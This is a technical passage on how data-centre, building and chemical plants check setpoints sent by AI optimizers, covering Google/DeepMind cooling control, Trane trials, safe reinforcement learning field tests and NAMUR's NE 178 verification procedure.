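When Google introduced direct control, the plants used 12% less electricity per ton of cooling than in the past, and nine months later they used about 30% less. With a 30% reduction, a plant that once needed 0.60 kW per ton would need about 0.42. Over the same nine months, the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million, and Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the additional data.

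The advisory system's 40% is the reduction in cooling energy during a test at one data centre, while direct control's 30% is an average saving over several data centres, measured against their own history. The figures therefore do not show that direct control saved less. Changes in weather, equipment or computing load can also affect a comparison with history, and Gamble and Gao do not explain whether they corrected for these.

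Google gave the optimizer a narrower operating range than it might have used and accepted smaller savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Suppose, with invented limits, that a site permits chilled water from 40 to 52°F and the optimizer may choose only from 43 to 49°F. The site's range check should then never reject a setpoint, and a rejection would point to a fault in the software or the network. If Google widened the optimizer's range to match the site's, there would be no margin, and a small disagreement between the two sets of limits could cause a rejection.

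Limits can also be so narrow that they block efficient setpoints. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the data-centre operators, was impressed that the system learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which saved energy. A minimum water temperature based on operators' usual choices would have blocked those setpoints, while one based on what the equipment can tolerate might have allowed them.

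### What a second check adds

A redundant check helps more when the two layers fail for different reasons. Suppose the permitted range is 40 to 52°F, and a setpoint of 46°F leaves the cloud but arrives as 146°F. The site rejects it, although the cloud had correctly approved the original. If the same fault turned 46°F into 50°F, the range check would miss it, so the message also needs an error-detecting code.

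The site's check also helps when software in the cloud goes wrong. If an update caused that software to skip its constraint test, for example, the site would still run its own. But if a program sends one chiller's setpoint to another, the site's check catches the error only if the value breaks the second chiller's limits.

Outdated limits may be the most common case. If a pump fails, operators might lower the site's maximum to 48°F while the list in the cloud still allows 52°F. If the optimizer then requests 50°F, the cloud check passes the request and the site refuses it. The operators can enforce the new limit without waiting for anyone to update the cloud. This fits Gamble and Gao's explanation that the second check leaves operators in full control of the operating boundaries.

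Now suppose the true maximum was 48°F, but an engineer copied 52°F from a different chiller's manual into both lists. A request for 50°F would pass both checks. Operators defined the cloud's constraints and control the site's boundaries, so the same people may well have written both lists from the same documents. A rule nobody thought of, such as a minimum gap between chilled-water and tower-water temperatures, would be missing from both. The cloud also gets its plant data from the site's sensors, so one faulty thermometer can cause a state check in either place to give the wrong result.

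A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the miss rate of each check, and let *c* be the share of bad setpoints that both miss for a common reason. If their other misses are independent, then

P(both miss) = *c* + (*m* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*)

Suppose each check alone misses 10% of bad setpoints, or 100 in every 1,000. If the misses have no common cause, both checks miss only 1%, or 10 in 1,000. If half of each check's misses come from errors that appear in both lists, *c* is 5% and both checks miss about 5.3%, or 53 in 1,000. Improving the code or adding a third copy of the list cannot bring that number below 50.

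To lower *c*, the site could have different people write the second list from different sources, or base its state checks on sensors that the cloud does not use. Monitoring the plant also helps, because it tests results instead of setpoints. In the example with the wrong manual, warm air at the servers would reveal the mistake if the limit on air temperature was right.

### Limits on random exploration

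*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google, gives more detail about the limits used in a separate cooling project. It describes a controller for the air-handling units on a server floor, which blow hot air over pipes of chilled water. Every 30 seconds, the controller set a fan speed and a valve opening for each of many dozens of units. These are direct commands to equipment rather than setpoints, but range and rate limits work the same way for both.

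The controller began with no knowledge of the plant and learned by making random changes for three hours, or 360 steps. The next value *u* of each fan or valve followed the rule

*u*_new = max(*u*_min, min(*u*_max, *u*_old + *v*))

where *v* is a random number between −Δ and Δ. The rule combines a rate limit of Δ per step with clamping to the permitted range. If a fan may run between 40 and 80% of full speed and is now at 78%, a random change of +4 points takes it to 80%, not 82%. Lazic and colleagues based the range on historical data. Where no such data exist, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. They limited the size of each step because large changes may wear out the hardware.

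After the exploration, the controller used its model to choose commands that would keep temperature and air pressure near their targets at low cost. The same limits still applied. The program calculated each change as Δ multiplied by a function whose value always lies between −1 and 1, so it could not generate a change larger than Δ. This avoids spending time on forbidden commands, but it puts the limits inside the software they restrict. A single bug there could both produce a bad command and remove the limit on it. Lazic and colleagues describe no second check on site like the one in the 2018 cooling system.

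These limits also apply to fans and valves, not to the temperature of the servers. Random steps could leave several neighbouring fans near their minimum, and the air would warm up even though every command was within its range. A reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (NIPS, 2018) asked in the published comments whether the researchers also monitored temperatures at critical points during exploration. The paper mentions no such safeguard. In normal use, the controller penalised the square of the temperature's distance from its target, which discourages overheating but sets no firm maximum.

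The controller used the median of each local group of sensors to limit the effect of faulty ones. If five thermometers read 24, 24, 25, 25 and 60°C, their average is 31.6°C but their median is 25°C. A site could use the same method in a state check, though it fails if most of the sensors in a group are wrong.

Temperatures stayed close to target most of the time, and Lazic and colleagues estimated that the method could save about 9% of the server floor's cooling costs. The existing controllers still cooled the floor more cheaply when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

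In the same experiment, control based on a model trained on a week of ordinary records cost about 7% more, under comparable conditions, than control based on a model trained on three hours of exploration, even though the first model had 56 times as much data. The old controllers had varied the fans and valves so little that the records contained little information about the effects of such changes. Very tight limits on exploration could cause the same problem, and the optimizer's poor model would then produce worse commands within those limits.

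### What Google has not published

Google has not published the constraints that its sites apply to setpoints from the cloud, or figures for rejected setpoints, failovers, human overrides or false rejections. One plant runs about 105,000 five-minute cycles a year, so even if the site rejected only one set of actions in a thousand, it would produce about 105 rejections a year to study. Without a count of rejections, Google's record of safe operation is as hard to interpret as Borealis's. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

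*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, describes other researchers' test of a cooling controller that first learned by imitation. A further step then corrected its actions. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that had only learned to avoid penalties, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the correction from that of the imitation.

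Google's recent accounts of its data centres add little about the cooling controller. Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, discuss efficient chips and the choice between air and water cooling, but do not mention the controller in those passages. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) do not mention it either. In *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google gives an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025, but does not credit any of it to AI control.

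Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the 2016 result as still the industry's best-known benchmark for this kind of software, but warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can expect. Google may still be using the controller, but these publications do not report whether Google ever widened the operating range or, if it did, how the site's checks performed.

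## Two commercial buildings: written limits and a learning controller

Google and DeepMind later adapted the data-centre optimizer to two commercial cooling plants, working with Trane, a provider of building control systems. Luo and colleagues describe the limits in these trials in much more detail than Google has for its own sites, including how hard the limits were to write down.

### Three months of alternating days

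One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the optimizer chose 12 values. Some were setpoints for water temperature, flow and pressure, and the rest were the numbers of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run.

Weather and occupancy strongly affect a plant's energy use, so the engineers switched daily between the optimizer and the plant's existing rules for three months at each site. They discarded data from the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

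The optimizer used about 9% less energy than the existing rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing rules before the trials, so the savings over an average plant might be larger. The optimizer did best in cool weather with light loads. On hot days the machines run near full capacity, which leaves fewer settings to choose from.

The existing rules also served as the fallback controller, so the trials give a rough estimate of the extra energy used by an unnecessary fallback. On average, an hour under those rules used 10 to 15% more energy than an hour under the optimizer. That is a small loss compared with a damaged chiller, which is a reason to make the check cautious.

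### From the optimizer to the equipment

The optimizer filtered its candidate actions before sending one. The building's control system then ran local safety checks on the chosen action and could alter it before passing it to the equipment. Luo and colleagues mention these checks only briefly, without listing them. Like clamping, altering one of 12 linked values can produce a combination that nobody chose and leave the optimizer learning from requests the plant never applied.

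The plant ignored the optimizer until an operator of the building's control system turned on a switch. This was a looser kind of operator confirmation, since the operator approved a period of AI control rather than each of the 288 sets of values sent in a day.

Control returned to the existing rules automatically if the optimizer had broken a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also end AI control by hand, after which Trane had to turn it back on. Requiring a manual restart keeps a faulty optimizer from resuming control immediately, but a false alarm at night could leave the plant on its old rules until someone arrives. The automatic return responded to limits already broken, so it could shorten the effects of a bad setpoint but not prevent them.

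### How the filter chose an action

In each cycle, the software generated up to about 100,000 combinations of the 12 values. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. For a reading with an upper limit, they predicted the highest value in that period. The networks had the same design and learned from the same data, but started from different random weights and received the data in different orders. When their predictions differed widely, the software treated the forecast as uncertain.

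It kept a combination only if

*μ* + *α* · *σ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions, *σ* is their standard deviation and *u* is the limit. The engineers set *α* to 1, which puts the safety margin at one standard deviation.

Suppose the supply water may not exceed 45°F and three candidates remain. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted peak (*μ*) | *σ* | *μ* + *σ* | Filter | Predicted power |
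|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2°F | 0.5 | 44.7°F | Keep | 300 ± 5 kW |
| B | 44.6°F | 0.7 | 45.3°F | Discard | 280 ± 10 kW |
| C | 44.8°F | 0.1 | 44.9°F | Keep | 290 ± 20 kW |

The filter discards B, although its average prediction is below the limit and it would use the least power. C has a higher predicted peak than B but passes because the networks' predictions for it are close together. The software then adds one standard deviation to the predicted power as well, giving 305 kW for A and 310 kW for C, and sends A.

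In 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day, the software explored by subtracting the standard deviation of the power instead of adding it, which favours C at 270 kW over A at 295 kW. Exploration could therefore waste some energy, but the candidates still had to pass the filter first.

The weak point is *σ*, which measures how far the networks disagree. Their disagreement can be much smaller than their error. If the supply thermometer reads 1°F too low, all ten networks learn from the low readings and agree on a forecast that is 1°F too low. Even if *σ* described the true error and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six.

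Early versions had a more basic fault. Their networks learned to predict from weather and load and often ignored the actions completely. The existing rules had kept many settings constant, so the records, like the ordinary ones from Google's server floor, contained little information about what those settings did. Such a network makes the same forecast for every candidate, so the filter has to keep all of them or none. The usual accuracy scores still looked good because the forecasts fit the records.

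The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what they expected from physics and past data. For example, running two chillers at a light load should use more energy than running one. These tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. The engineers also cut the networks' inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and trained them only on data from days when the optimizer was in control.

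### Limits on settings and limits on readings

The optimizer had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. It could guarantee only the first group.

A limit on an action might require a chiller's setpoint to be no higher than 42°F. The setpoint is known before it is sent, so the software can compare it with the limit and discard it if it is too high. This guarantees only that the optimizer's requests follow the rules as written. A rule may still be wrong, or the building's control system may change the value afterwards.

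A limit on a reading might require the supply water to stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. Whether it does depends on the action, the weather and the people in the building. If a lunchtime crowd fills the restaurants, the water comes back warmer than the networks predicted, and the reading can rise above 45°F even after a reasonable action. The filter keeps to such limits only if its predictions are right. In the trials, the optimizer met them most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did.

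The site managers could accept small violations of these limits, but the engineers found it very hard to get them to say how much a violation should count against energy savings, so the software could not trade one off against the other. A penalty based on such a figure would not have guaranteed that the limits were met. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, notes that controllers trained with penalties have no hard guarantee at each decision. The remedies it lists include formal safety filters and a final step that moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one, which amounts to clamping several values at once.

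The 15-minute forecast was also too short for some decisions. One rule allowed a chiller to switch on or off at most once every two hours. Turning a chiller off at noon might look fine until 12:15 but leave the building short of cooling at 1:00, an hour before the chiller could restart. So the engineers used hand-written rules instead of the networks to decide how many chillers to run.

### Writing the limits down

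A site manager can usually look at a situation and tell whether it is acceptable. Listing every unacceptable situation in advance, as inequalities, was new to the managers in these trials. One limit on a temperature *t*₁ read

*t*₁ ≤ min(*h*₃, 3 + max(*h*₁, min(*l*₁, *l*₁ + (*h*₁ − *l*₁)/(*h*₂ − *l*₂) · (*o*₁ − *l*₂))))

The symbols on the right stand for sensor readings and values that the manager had picked, and these could change over time. The formula can be read as a limit that changes with the weather. Suppose *o*₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the manager wants water at 50°F when it is 60°F outside and at 44°F when it is 80°F outside. At 70°F outside, the sloping part gives 47°F. The rule adds 3 degrees of tolerance, so the limit is 50°F unless the overall cap *h*₃ is lower. If the manager then changes the 44 to 42, the limit at 70°F outside drops to 49°F, and any copy of the old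 rule elsewhere is out of date.

Some sensors also reported values in different units from the constants in the limits, which the engineers discovered while cleaning the data. In a running check, the same mismatch could block every request or let every request through.

Sensible limits can also contradict each other. In a hypothetical case, the load requires two chillers, each of which needs at least 1,500 gallons of condenser water per minute, but the operators have capped the total flow at 2,700 because one pump is under repair. Two chillers need 3,000, so no permitted action is left. The same problem arose in the trials, where the filtering removed every candidate action in some cycles. The engineers then had to work out which limits conflicted and ask Trane which of them were necessary.

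The limits on readings could have the same effect when a reading is already past its limit. If the supply water is at 46°F, no action can bring it below 45°F immediately, so every candidate's predicted peak breaks the limit, including that of the candidate that would cool the water fastest. A filter could instead keep the candidate with the smallest violation, but someone would first have to decide which limits it may break.

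Other limits were too tight. Readings under the existing rules also broke some of them. When the engineers compared the two controllers' decisions, they found several cases where the existing rules had taken an action that the optimizer would have chosen but was forbidden to take. They worked with Trane to relax those limits.

Years of ordinary operation are decent evidence that an action is harmless, though a plant can also break a real limit for years and wear out its equipment faster. The comparison can reveal limits that block good actions, because those actions appear in the log of the old rules, but it can't reveal missing limits, because neither controller's log marks violations of a rule that nobody wrote. Tuning a check this way will therefore tend to loosen it.

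### The 47°F setpoint

These trials produced the calibration case described earlier, in which a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. A simple 45°F cap on the setpoint would have blocked the optimizer's sound request for 47°F. Clamping the request to 45°F would have made the water colder than necessary and the compressor work harder.

A state check can allow for the difference. Let *d* be the chiller's reading minus the main sensor's reading, and test

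*a* − *d* ≤ 45

When *d* = 2, a setpoint of 47°F passes and 48°F fails. The site has to measure *d* while only one chiller is running, because the main pipe carries a mixture of water from different chillers when more are running. Luo and colleagues point out that *d* may not indicate a fault even then, because the two sensors measure the water in slightly different places.

A technician may recalibrate the chiller's thermometer. Luo and colleagues recorded a jump in the readings after one such recalibration. If *d* falls to zero overnight, a setpoint of 47°F gives 47°F water at the main sensor. The optimizer retrains only once a day, on data that still come mostly from before the change, so it may keep requesting 47°F. A state check that uses last week's *d* accepts the request, while the plain cap, which was wrong the day before, correctly rejects it.

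The main sensor could also be the faulty one, in which case the water really is 2°F too warm and the state check does not detect it. If each of the other chillers, running alone, also reads 2°F above the main sensor, the fault is more likely in the main sensor.

### How often checks intervened

Luo and colleagues don't report how many actions were altered or how many handovers were forced. They could have counted both from the logs, since about 45 days of AI control at each site, at 288 cycles a day, would have produced some 13,000 sets of requests. Without these counts, the reported savings are also harder to judge. If the engineers treated a forced return like any other handover, they excluded the two hours after it from the comparison, and the optimizer may have run into problems in those hours.

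Later trials provide few counts to compare with this, partly because most research on learning controllers for heating and cooling is done only in simulation. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) knew of only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed field tests in homes of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Trane optimizer. Even the effects on comfort are hard to compare because studies report them differently. The 2026 review cites one study that reports a change of less than 0.5°C, another that reports temperatures within 1.2°C of the setpoints, and a third that gives a predicted share of dissatisfied occupants.

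Mulayim and colleagues tested two optimizers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. The software sent thermostat setpoints over the internet, and a fixed rule barred any below 17°C. They do not report how often the rule acted, but they do report three complaints of discomfort under the learning controller. In two of these cases, the occupants were cold even though the setpoint and the room were both at 18°C, which was above the limit and matched the preference they had given for that time.

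The learning controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint, but only 8.0% less after a correction for the lower indoor temperature. Much of the saving apparently came from keeping the house cooler, which a lower limit of 17°C does not prevent.

Mulayim and colleagues also recommend that, after sending a setpoint, the software read back the thermostat's setting and learn from the result only if the two match. The same step would let an optimizer like Trane's detect when the building had changed a requested setpoint.

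The fullest count comes from a trial of household electricity control. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, built four copies of a house's electrical system in Belgium, with real batteries and solar panels, and heaters in place of appliances and a car charger. They rotated four controllers among the copies over 48 test days. Every 15 minutes, a controller sent setpoints for the battery and the charger. Every five seconds, a safety layer compared the setpoints with the latest measurements and, if the house was about to draw too much from the grid, replaced them with the nearest permitted values. The safety layer ran almost 830,000 times for each controller.

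| Controller | Interventions by the safety layer | Energy drawn above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | Most | 408.4 Wh |
| Reinforcement learning | Many | 593.9 Wh |
| Predictive control | Unexpectedly many | 295.5 Wh |
| Decision trees | Fewest | 27.1 Wh |

The simple rules needed the most corrections. They emptied the battery early, so it had no charge left when the car and the household drew power at the same time. A high number of corrections is therefore weak evidence that a learning controller is dangerous, at least without a count for simple rules in the same plant.

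The last column shows what got past the safety layer. The amounts are small. With reinforcement learning, they came to about 0.06% of the energy taken from the grid. Many of the misses occurred because the predictive controller and the safety layer relied on the same wrong battery figures. Some batteries delivered less power at low charge than the manufacturers' documents suggested. Suppose the house and the car need 11 kW and the battery is supposed to supply 3 kW. The safety layer predicts a draw of 8 kW from the grid, which is below the limit of 9.2 kW, and does nothing. If the battery supplies no power, the house draws all 11 kW from the grid. Badly synchronized measurements and heater calibration errors caused other misses.

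The worst mistake was in the limit itself, which Ruddick and colleagues had written in kilowatts of active power, the part of the power that does useful work. A circuit breaker responds to the total current, which the heaters' electronics made larger than the active power implied. One house's main breaker blew while the safety layer was enforcing the limit as written. Halfway through the trial, the researchers rewrote the limit to account for the total current, which lowered it in practice from 9.2 to about 8.7 kW.

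The safety layer's calculation also crashed occasionally, for reasons the researchers could not identify. It was available 99.97% of the time, which leaves roughly 250 failed runs per controller. The trial did not measure false rejections, so it does not show how many interventions were needed.

A newer system has the checks but no record of real use yet. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller for the cooling valves of 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel. A rate limit allows each valve to move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. A unit automatically returns to the old control only when its measured rate of violations reaches 60%. In a simulation of one unit, the new controller only reduced comfort violations from 57.4% to 42.3%, so the 60% threshold may be less lax than it sounds.

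Since September 2026 the controller has run in the hotel in shadow mode, which means that it logs its suggestions but they are not applied. Ali and colleagues report that the rate limit "barely engages", and give a mean change of 5.6 percentage points. The mean doesn't show how often the limit engaged, since nine changes of 1 point and one of 47 also average 5.6, and the suggestions for one type of unit did swing between extremes.

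## The chemical industry's procedure for verifying outside requests

Google, Borealis and Trane each made their own arrangements for accepting an optimizer's setpoints, but the chemical industry has a common procedure from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* lists it as recommendation NE 178, "Verification of Request", dated 10 March 2025. A request here is a message from outside software to change something in the plant, such as a setpoint.

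NAMUR's recommendations describe the state of the art, and companies often use them in discussions with manufacturers, but NAMUR does not regard them as pure standards. The idea behind NE 178 is several years older than the document. *NOA Verification of Request*, a German conference paper from 2018, already dealt with bringing the results of cloud services back into a plant.

NE 178 is part of the NAMUR Open Architecture, which keeps the control system separate from the software that monitors and optimizes the plant. Plant data leave the control system through a gateway, which must not compromise the control system's security, according to NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021). The gateway is often a data diode, which carries data only outward, so a new setpoint has to enter by a second route, where the steps of NE 178 are carried out.

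### Six steps for one motor

NE 178 lists the steps but does not specify how to implement them. In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) built a version with all six steps and published sample rules for it. Zhao is also a member of the working group for Verification of Request, so this is not an independent test of the idea.

In their example, an administrator requests that a stirring motor in a process unit called HC10 run at 700 revolutions per minute (rpm). The message contains the administrator's name and password, the time of writing, a description, the type of change ("motor speed configuration"), the unit (HC10), the new value (700) and a priority.

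The first step, authentication and authorization, establishes who sent the request and what that sender may change. The server checks the sending program's certificate and the user's password, then looks up the user's role in a list of permissions. In the sample list, the administrator may change the motor speed in HC10, while Alice, an operator, may adjust flow rates there but not motor speeds. Cindy is an operator for a second unit, but the list gives that role no permissions. If that is an oversight, the server would falsely reject every good request from Cindy.

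Request verification, the second step, checks only the form of the message. The sample rules require a description, a priority above zero, at least one parameter and a non-empty value. The 700 rpm request meets all four requirements, but a request for 7,000 rpm or "fast" would too, because the rules don't check the size or type of the value.

Mapping translates the request into the control system's own terms, so the sender doesn't need to know them. The software looks for a rule with the same name as the requested type of change. If there is none, the request fails. In this case it finds a rule that points to the motor's speed setpoint, gives the unit as rpm and sets an upper limit of 2,000. This step may be the procedure's best protection against an intruder, because outside software can change only the values that engineers have listed.

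Propagation queues requests without testing them. The requests wait on the device's disk, where they survive a power cut. When the software finishes with one request, it takes the waiting request with the highest priority. Valve World Expo's summary of NE 178 leaves propagation out of the sequence of steps.

The fifth step is acceptance, a state check on the plant's general readiness. The sample rules require that key personnel are present, that the equipment is available and idle, and that there are no warnings.

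Mapping verification, the last step, checks the final values. The software calculates the number it will write to each setpoint, converting any relative change, such as 30%, to an absolute value. It compares each number with the limits from the mapping step. Since 700 is below the limit of 2,000, the software writes 700 to the motor's setpoint and reports the change as done.

The idle rule suits the plants Zhao and colleagues had in mind, which consist of small process units that a company can rearrange for new products. But it would block most of the optimizers described so far. For example, a chiller that had to be idle for every change could not take a new setpoint every five minutes. Users can edit the rules, so staff at a cooling plant could write their own version of the acceptance step, but that version would need another way to recognize a bad moment for a change.

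### Old requests and repeated requests

Acceptance and the final check come after the queue, so they can use readings from the time of the change rather than the time of sending. The setpoint may still be out of date. The sample rules include no age check, although every request includes the time it was written. For the 700 rpm request, that time was 19:00:00, and the server recorded its receipt at 19:13:28. Someone had probably typed in a round number for the time, but a site with a five-minute age limit would have rejected the request. Such a limit would be particularly useful after a power cut, when the disk may still hold yesterday's requests.

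Relative changes can compound when a request is repeated. Suppose the setpoint is 700 rpm and an optimizer requests 30% more, but the reply gets lost and the optimizer keeps repeating the request. The first four requests raise the setpoint to 910, 1,183, 1,538 and 1,999 rpm, all within the limit of 2,000, so only the fifth is rejected. If the optimizer had requested 910 rpm instead, repeating the message would have left the setpoint at 910.

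### All the changes or none

Pakala and Diedrich explain in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* that the plant may carry out a request to change several setpoints together only if every change is possible. Otherwise the whole request fails.

A sample rule published by Zhao and colleagues shows why the procedure rejects an entire request when one value exceeds its limit. Two pumps feed materials A and B in a ratio of 1 to 3, and their power must stay below 20 kW for A and 30 kW for B. Assume, for simplicity, that the pumps are identical and that flow is proportional to power. Pump A is running at 8 kW and pump B at 24 kW. An optimizer requests 50% more of both materials, which would take 12 kW for A and 36 kW for B, exceeding B's limit. Clamping B to just under 30 kW would change the ratio to about 1 to 2.5, leaving too much A in the mixture. The all-or-nothing rule instead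 leaves both pumps at their current power, which keeps the ratio at 1 to 3.

Rejecting the whole request when one value fails avoids a problem that clamping could cause in a chiller plant, where the adjusted values might form a combination nobody chose. However, one mistaken limit can then block a large request. If each of 12 values had an independent 1% chance of being falsely rejected, the whole request would be rejected about 11% of the time.

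### Feedback and the log

Each step can send back a message about the request's progress. According to Valve World Expo's summary of NE 178, this feedback should give the sender the request's status without revealing internal information about the plant.

Rejection messages are hard to write well, as the system that Zhao and colleagues built shows. When the acceptance step failed, the message gave the absence of key personnel as the reason. That helps an honest sender, but it helps an intruder at least as much. When a value was outside its range, the message stated only that the request had failed the mapping verification, which doesn't give an optimizer enough information to choose between trying 1,990 rpm and 1,500 rpm.

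A patient sender can work out a limit even if the message is vague. If the limit is a whole number of rpm between 1 and 4,096, the sender can find it in 12 requests by halving the remaining range each time. But every accepted request would change the motor's setpoint, and the log would record all 12 requests.

Pakala and Diedrich, who worked from a draft of NE 178, describe two precautions. A sender who fails authentication gets no reply, and messages from the server nearest the plant go first to an intermediate server, which verifies them before forwarding anything. The intermediate server would be the natural place to remove the detail about absent staff, while the full message stays in the log.

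The log records requests and feedback with their times. A plant that kept such a log would have the figures that Google and Trane's partners did not publish, including how many requests failed and at which step.

### Closing the inlet of a water tank

The motor's limit of 2,000 rpm is an ordinary range check, but range checks don't help with some requests. Pakala and Diedrich give the example of a tank with a pump, an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor. Outside software can request only that the plant open or close the inlet valve. The water supply is about to end permanently, and the software requests that the plant close the valve.

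Both positions are permitted, so there is no forbidden value to catch. Whether closing the valve does harm depends on how much water is in the tank. The final step therefore reads the level and rejects the request if the level is below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum. With invented thresholds of 20 and 80 cm, the test is

*h* ≥ (20 + 80) / 2 = 50

where *h* is the level in centimetres. At 62 cm the request passes, and at 45 cm it fails.

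This check is more specific than the acceptance rules for the motor. A plant can be idle, free of warnings and staffed, and still have too little water in the tank. But if the level sensor sticks at 62 cm while the real level falls to 30 cm, the request still passes.

Once the request passes, the plant closes the inlet and then the outlet. Pakala and Diedrich assume that both valves respond correctly. If the outlet jammed open, the tank would drain with no water coming in. The all-or-nothing rule governs the decision to make the changes, but it can't guarantee that the equipment completes them. For that, the software would have to read back both valves' positions afterwards and handle a half-finished change.

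### One valid request and seven invalid ones

Zhao and colleagues tested their system in a laboratory, on an industrial computer connected to the control server of a modular plant. The link to the cloud was not ready, so plant operators sent the requests by hand. The system carried out the one valid request, which was for 700 rpm. Each of the other seven cases targeted one function.

| Function tested | Fault |
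|---|---|
| Authentication | The user failed authentication |
| Authorization | Alice had no permission for the change |
| Request verification | The description was missing |
| Mapping | No rule matched the type of change |
| Propagation | The queue was empty |
| Acceptance | Key personnel were absent |
| Mapping verification | The value was outside its range |

In all seven cases, the system changed nothing in the plant and logged the expected message. So the rules run as written. This was worth testing because the system has five programs and several rule files, and a misspelled name in one of those files can easily make it fail.

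The results do not give a miss rate. In one of the seven cases, the software was fetching from an empty queue, so there was no request. Five others had faults unrelated to the setpoint's value. Only the remaining case involved a bad setpoint, which broke a limit the engineers had written down beforehand.

Seven cases would be too few even if they had been a random sample of bad requests, because a check that misses 35% of bad requests has about a 5% chance of stopping seven in a row. There is even less evidence on false rejections. Zhao and colleagues write that valid requests ran "with full reliability and correctness", but they list only one such request, and a check that blocked half of all valid requests would let a single one through half the time.

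None of the invalid requests was within range but harmful. Such a request could arise if the recipe changed and HC10 held a thick paste, so that 700 rpm would overload the motor. The same request from the administrator would still pass all six steps, because the sample rules don't cover the vessel's contents.

A unit error could also get through. An optimizer that worked in radians per second would send 700 rpm as about "73". The request has no field for the unit, and the sample rule has an upper limit but no lower one, so the software would read the value as 73 rpm and the motor would turn at about a tenth of the intended speed.

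Authentication doesn't help in either case, because the sender is genuine. To measure how often such setpoints get through, researchers would need a large collection of bad setpoints that nobody designed with the rules in mind, such as the recorded mistakes of a working optimizer.

### One computer on site or several in the cloud

Engineers who have worked on Verification of Request disagree about where its steps should run. Zhao and colleagues put all six steps on one computer at the plant. They contrast this with a design by Grüner and Trosten (2023), which uses Microsoft's Azure cloud and spreads the steps over message brokers, on-site computers and the control system.

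One reason to run the checks in the cloud is convenience. *Verification of Request*, a post by the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, mentions scaling and life cycle among the advantages of cloud-based optimization software, and the same advantages could apply to the checks. A company with 50 plants could update a shared check once instead of 50 times. The cloud software could also discard malformed messages before they reach any plant.

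Zhao and colleagues object that the cloud exposes the checks to attacks and makes the plant depend on an outside provider. They add that a design spread over so many devices is harder to maintain and to move to another plant. Grüner and Trosten's version also requires equipment that supports OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard, and many older devices do not. The single computer can translate for some of them.

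But an intruder who takes over the single computer controls every step. Zhao and colleagues run the five programs in separate software containers, which limits the spread of faults but probably would not contain a determined attack on the computer itself. They also let an optimizer installed on that computer skip the first step, because only the system's manager can install it there. Whichever design a plant chooses, acceptance and the final check seem better done on site, where a slow connection cannot leave them relying on old readings.

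### Fixed rules or a model of the plant

Azarmipour and colleagues (2020) used a digital twin, a software model of the plant, to validate requests. Zhao and colleagues reject this approach because each case needs its own model. Their rules are short text files that engineers can write with an editing tool and adapt for another plant.

The rules take little computation, but someone still has to work out the right limits for every plant, which took a lot of effort in the two commercial buildings. A model might have caught the thick paste in HC10 if it had included the paste. Fixed rules have a clearer advantage when a request fails, because the log can show which rule the request broke.

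Researchers also disagree about how much information about the plant the checking software should have. In Pakala and Diedrich's water-tank design, the server that first receives requests has complete information about the plant's structure. Zhao and colleagues complain that Pakala and Diedrich neither justify this nor discuss the risk to confidential information. Zhao and colleagues' own rule files also contain internal names and limits, but only for the settings that outside software may change.

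### Automatic or human acceptance

According to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 calls for efforts to automate the acceptance step and avoid human intervention. Zhao and colleagues agree, arguing that automation saves operators work, shortens downtime and removes a source of mistakes. But CISA recommends keeping a person in the loop when AI actively controls industrial equipment. An operator might know about the paste in HC10 even though no rule mentions it.

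The sample rules fall somewhere in between, since they require key personnel to be present but don't require anyone to approve the change. The software checks a true-or-false value in the control system to determine whether those personnel are present. If someone has to switch that value off at the end of a shift and forgets, the software would let requests through while the building is empty.

### Commercial systems

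Companies have publicly demonstrated parts of this procedure since 2017. In an undated post, Yokogawa describes three demonstrations from 2017 and 2018, in which software outside the control system diagnosed a valve, a flow meter and a pH sensor. A guard program let data through only if it was encrypted, came from a registered application and had values in a specified range. The data appeared as guidance on the operators' screens, so the software could affect the plant only if a person acted on it. When Yokogawa wrote the post, no complete system of this kind was on the market.

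Zhao and colleagues write that industry has still not fully implemented the NE 178 mechanism, and that existing implementations are mostly proprietary. They name ABB and Emerson as suppliers. The two companies' published information about their current products only partly supports these claims.

ABB's Automation Extended separates critical control functions from newer applications such as AI tools (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). ABB's Stefan Basenach explains in Automation World's *ABB's Automation Extended* (2026) that an AI-developed setpoint can enter the control system through a connection based on the NAMUR Open Architecture. An operator has to approve the change first, whereas NE 178 favours automation.

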